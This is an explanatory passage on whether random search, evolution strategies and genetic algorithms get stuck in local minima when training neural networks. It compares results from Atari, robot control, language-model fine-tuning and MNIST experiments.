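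The number of weights can also overstate the difficulty of the task. Salimans and colleagues gave the example of a linear model in which every input is duplicated. This doubles the number of weights, but the search proceeds exactly as before if its step sizes are adjusted. Redundant weights therefore need not slow a random search.

Averaging many trials also changes the landscape. An evolution strategy climbs the average score of the altered networks around its current position, which is a blurred version of the original score. Blurring can remove a trap even where there is no saddle point. The curve x⁴ − 2x² + x/2 + 2 has a poor dip at x = 0.93 that stops a search by small steps. If the search adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to x, the average loss is

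x⁴ − x²/2 + x/2 + 1.69,

which has a single dip near x = −0.66. A search that follows this average moves left from the trap, straight through the hump. With a standard deviation below about 0.42, the poor dip survives the blurring and the search stays there.

The method had trouble on Atari, but the problem resembled Minsky's mesas more than his false peaks. Randomly altered networks often took the same action whatever was on the screen, so their scores gave little information about which changes were useful. Salimans and colleagues fixed this by rescaling the signals inside the network, using statistics from a fixed set of images.

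They also got slightly better results with a larger network and suggested that larger networks have fewer local minima, citing Kawaguchi. His theorem doesn't support this, because it predicts no difference between small and large networks.

### A genetic algorithm with four million weights

In *Deep Neuroevolution*, Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2017) tested a genetic algorithm, which does not estimate a gradient. It kept a population of 1,000 networks, each with more than four million weights. In every generation it chose the highest-scoring networks as parents, copied them with a small random change to every weight, and carried the best network over unchanged. This is closer than an evolution strategy to accept-if-better search, the method that the local-minimum objection describes.

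They compared the genetic algorithm with A3C, the evolution strategy and DQN, which learns to predict the value of each action, on 13 Atari games. It beat each of them on six games. It played five times as many frames as DQN but used about a fifth of the computation, and it finished in about four hours on one desktop computer, while DQN took seven to ten days. When they ran it six times longer, its score improved on every game, so it had not been stuck at a peak.

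Blind sampling did surprisingly well too. Such and colleagues drew networks from the distribution of starting weights, with the same budget of frames, and kept the best. This beat DQN on three games, the evolution strategy on three and A3C on six. In Frostbite, the player jumps between moving icebergs to build an igloo and then enters it. One randomly drawn network did this, with a median score of 3,170 over 200 new games, compared with an average of 797 for DQN. Blind sampling does not improve networks by small steps, so saddle points played no part in this result. Good settings must have been fairly common near the starting weights. The genetic algorithm still beat blind sampling on all 13 games, and the difference was statistically significant on nine, so selection and repeated small changes helped.

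The same paper contains the clearest case of trapping. A simulated robot received an 84 × 84 pixel image of a maze, and its reward depended on its straight-line distance from the goal. With the genetic algorithm, the robot got stuck in a dead end close to the goal. The evolution strategy, DQN and a variant of A3C also failed. A version of the genetic algorithm that ignored the reward and favoured new behaviour reached the goal.

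The search did not escape that dead end even with more than four million weights. Extra weights give a network more ways to produce a given behaviour, but they do not change the reward for it. If every slight change in the robot's route takes it further from the goal, every small change to the weights lowers the reward or leaves it the same. Because the trap comes from the task, adding neurons does not turn it into a saddle point.

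### Robot controllers without a network

In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) removed the hidden layers, so each motor command was a weighted sum of the robot's sensor readings. The simulated humanoid has 376 readings and 17 motors, which makes 6,392 weights. They tried random directions forwards and backwards, discarded the least useful ones, and moved along the rest in proportion to the difference in reward.

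On one machine with 48 processors, half of 100 runs reached the target reward within 21 minutes. The evolution strategy had taken about ten minutes on 1,440 processors, and TRPO about a day. Mania and colleagues estimated that the evolution strategy, then the fastest competitor, needed at least 15 times as much computation as their method. They also found that results varied widely between runs and that the trained controllers did not always achieve high rewards.

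The mechanism that Fukumizu and Amari found depends on splitting hidden neurons, so it cannot explain this result for a controller that has none. If a linear controller can also learn to walk, the success of neural networks in the earlier robot experiments is poor evidence that their extra weights removed any local minima.

### Fine-tuning models with billions of weights

For years, evolution strategies typically used populations of 10,000 or more, even on networks with a few million weights or fewer. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used a population of 30 on language models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion weights. Gradient descent had already pretrained these models to predict large amounts of text, so the evolution strategy only had to fine-tune them for a narrower task.

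The task was Countdown, in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can reach 22 from 3, 5 and 7 with 3 × 5 + 7. In each of 500 rounds, Qiu and colleagues made 30 copies of the model, added noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every weight, and scored the copies' answers. They then moved the original model's weights by the average of the 30 changes, weighted by score. They compared this evolution strategy with PPO and GRPO, two reinforcement learning methods that use back-propagation, using the same number of scored answers for each method. Averaged over seven models, the evolution strategy raised accuracy by 36.4 percentage points, compared with 17.9 for PPO and about 21 for GRPO.

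The baseline results are less certain than the evolution strategy's. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, repeated the comparison on some of the same models, using their own settings and about a third as many rounds. The table gives the percentage of Countdown problems solved in each study.

| Model | Evolution strategy, 2025 | Evolution strategy, 2026 | PPO, 2025 | PPO, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
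| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 14.4 | 14.9 | 0.3 | 14.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 37.3 | 44.2 | 14.2 | 27.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 60.5 | 55.6 | 20.1 | 35.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 61.2 | 60.3 | 42.8 | 9.9 |

The evolution strategy's scores roughly agree between the two studies, while PPO's differ by as much as 33 points. On the smallest model, the evolution strategy beats PPO by 14 points in one study and by almost nothing in the other. These results are better evidence that evolution strategies work on these models than of how much they beat reinforcement learning.

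Thirty trials are enough, which is surprising because if all seven billion weights mattered equally, the average of 30 random changes would be almost perpendicular to the best direction, with a cosine of about 0.00007. Qiu and colleagues suggest that only a few directions matter in fine-tuning, which agrees with the duplicated-inputs example. They also suggest that the score is jagged and that averaging smooths it, but they have no direct evidence for this.

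### Random guesses around a pretrained model

Gan and Isola dropped the repeated steps. They made random changes to a pretrained model, each starting from the original weights, and measured the share of changed models that did at least as well as the original. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this share rose from 0% for a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion weights to 64% for one with 32 billion. On Countdown it rose from 8% to 60%. The share of changes that improved accuracy by a fixed margin, such as five points, also rose with model size.

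About half of all small random changes are improvements on an ordinary slope, so a share near 60% does not require an unusual landscape. The 0% for the smallest model on GSM8K is what one would expect near a local peak. The large models were not on a peak of the task score because pretraining had never optimised that score. It had minimised the average loss over many kinds of text, and the weights that are best on average need not be best for any one task. Gan and Isola found that the changes that helped most on one task tended to make the model worse at others.

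Their training method, RandOpt, draws 5,000 random changes, scores each on 200 training questions, keeps the best 50 and lets the resulting models vote on each answer. They gave all the methods the same amount of training computation. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the model with three billion weights. In the third task, the model sorts chemical reactions into ten classes.

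| Method | Countdown | GSM8K | Chemical reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 10.0 | 79.8 | 38.5 |
| No fine-tuning, with voting | 12.8 | 82.5 | 43.2 |
| PPO | 35.3 | 83.1 | 44.7 |
| GRPO | 32.6 | 83.2 | 49.7 |
| Evolution strategy | 55.6 | 85.8 | 52.9 |
| Evolution strategy, with voting | 61.9 | 87.9 | 39.8 |
| RandOpt | 58.4 | 87.1 | 42.3 |

RandOpt beat PPO and GRPO on the first two tasks partly because it used a vote, while those methods answered only once. On the chemistry task it did slightly worse than a vote among answers from the unchanged model. Voting also takes 50 times as much computation per answer, although Gan and Isola recovered most of the gain on GSM8K by training a single model on the voting models' answers.

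Some of RandOpt's improvement on GSM8K came only from better formatting. Under a strict checker, it corrected the format of a right answer on 19.0% of the questions and replaced a wrong answer with a right one on 12.3%.

Guessing from a fixed point also has diminishing returns. If the score depended linearly on the weights, the best of 5,000 random changes would be about 3.7 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 50,000 only about 4.2. A search that moves after every round can keep improving. Gan and Isola saw the improvement flatten for large models and large numbers of guesses, and thought that going further might again require a more structured search.

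Without pretraining, RandOpt scored close to zero at every model size. In a smaller experiment, the task was to continue simple curves, and each network was tested with 1,000 random changes. Untrained networks had no good solutions nearby. Networks trained on a mixture of curves had many, while a network trained only on straight lines was already so good at straight lines that no change helped.

### Weight perturbation on handwritten digits

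Training from random starting weights is a harder test of the objection, because gradient descent has not already found a good region. In *Approaching Backpropagation Accuracy with Weight Perturbation on MNIST* (2026), Patrick Inoue reports such runs, which he did for a master's thesis in 2023. The network had 784 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and ten outputs, for a total of 79,510 weights including biases. His method was close to Spall's, but each update compared the loss before and after one random change to all the weights, instead of trying the change in both directions.

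The network classified about 96.8% of the test images correctly after 450,000 updates with batches of 4,000 images, and about 97% with batches of 10,000. Back-propagation reached between 97.5% and 98% early in training. Züge and colleagues had earlier reached only 92.3% on a network of this shape, after 50,000 updates with batches of 1,000. Much of the gap between their result and back-propagation's therefore came from stopping too soon and from noisy updates.

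With batches of 4,000, the run amounts to 30,000 passes through the training images, while back-propagation reached 97.4% in ten. Random search was therefore about 3,000 times slower on this task, compared with less than seven times for the chemotaxis algorithm on parity networks with at most 136 weights. The factor of 3,000 lies between the two estimates for a network of this size, which are about 280 if only the length of a step limits learning and about 80,000 if the loss curves equally in every direction.

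Inoue also reports 90.2% after ten passes with specially chosen settings. Ten passes in batches of 2,000 are 300 updates, which is hard to reconcile with the tens of thousands that the same network needed to reach 92% or 93% in his longer runs. The longer runs are a better guide to how much computation the method needs.

### Good solutions nearby or a way down

A search may succeed because it can move downhill from saddle points, or because good settings are so common that it soon lands on one. Blind sampling can help separate these explanations because it never follows a path. If blind sampling solves a task, good settings are common. If it fails where a local search succeeds, the local search must have followed a path, though that path may have been an ordinary slope with no saddle points.

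In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023), Chiang and colleagues tested networks with randomly drawn weights and found that those that happened to fit the training data also did well on new data. *Neural Redshift* (2024) attributes this to the fact that ordinary networks compute simple functions for most random weights. The networks that fit the data therefore usually do so with a simple function. The result held with a different loss function but not with an architecture that had no bias toward simple functions.

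Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a related result for large ReLU networks whose weights are drawn uniformly, within a bounded range, from all settings that fit the training data. If a much smaller network can also explain the data, the number of examples needed for good predictions grows roughly with the product of the widths and depths of both networks. For a small network of width 10 and depth 3 and a large one of width 1,000 and depth 10, that product is 300,000, while the large network has about nine million weights. So many settings of the large network reproduce the small one that they take up most of the volume of settings that fit the data.

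Besides providing escape directions through neuron splitting, spare weights increase the number of places where a search can find a good solution, whether or not they remove any traps.

But both results concern the quality of the settings that fit the data, not how likely a random draw is to find them. If a random network's answers to yes-or-no questions were like coin tosses, fitting 20 examples would take about a million draws, and fitting 100 would take about 10³⁰. A bias toward simple functions improves these odds when the right answers follow a simple rule, but Madhow and Wang state that their procedure is infeasible to run.

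The experiments since 2017 give mixed results on this test. Blind sampling did well on some Atari games, which can be explained by good settings being common enough to find by chance, without saddle points. Guessing also works near the weights of a large pretrained model, where gradient descent has already done most of the training. On MNIST, a random setting of the weights gets about one image in ten right, and no feasible number of draws would reach 97%, so Inoue's network must have followed a path down from its random start. This is the best evidence here against the claim that a random search stops at the first poor minimum. However, he recorded accuracy and not curvature, so nobody knows whether the network passed any saddle points on the way.

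### Where random search still loses

Random search is most clearly worse than back-propagation where back-propagation can calculate an exact gradient, usually because of noise. In Inoue's experiments, a network with five hidden layers reached about 93% accuracy with batches of 10,000 images, but with batches of 4,000 its accuracy rose and then collapsed. Smaller steps, or averages over four or ten random changes, stabilized training but did not close the gap. He also proved that, under certain smoothness conditions, averaging over enough random changes makes the search follow the path of gradient descent as closely as one likes for a fixed number of steps. A trap that gradient descent avoids would then not stop the search, but the averaging might take an impractical number of loss measurements.

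Such and colleagues found that their genetic algorithm took about 15 times as long as the evolution strategy to teach the simulated humanoid to walk, and did slightly worse. They could not explain why. In 2024, Sanchez Carmona and colleagues used another genetic algorithm, mentioned by Qiu and colleagues, to fine-tune about 9.5 million weights of a language network, and got worse results than with Adam. Of the failures described here, only the one in the maze has been traced to a trap, and gradient methods failed there too.

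Vegesna and Dahal (2025), in *Decoupling Search and Learning in Neural Net Training*, consider the space of weights too large to search at random, so they search the network's internal signals instead. For each training image, an evolutionary search looks for signals that lead to the right answer. Gradient descent then trains the weights of a network three times as deep as the one used in the search to produce those signals. Searching for signals is easier than searching for weights because each image can have its own signals, whereas a single setting of the weights has to work for every image. The trained networks came close to the accuracy of ordinary gradient descent on MNIST and on two sets of small photographs.
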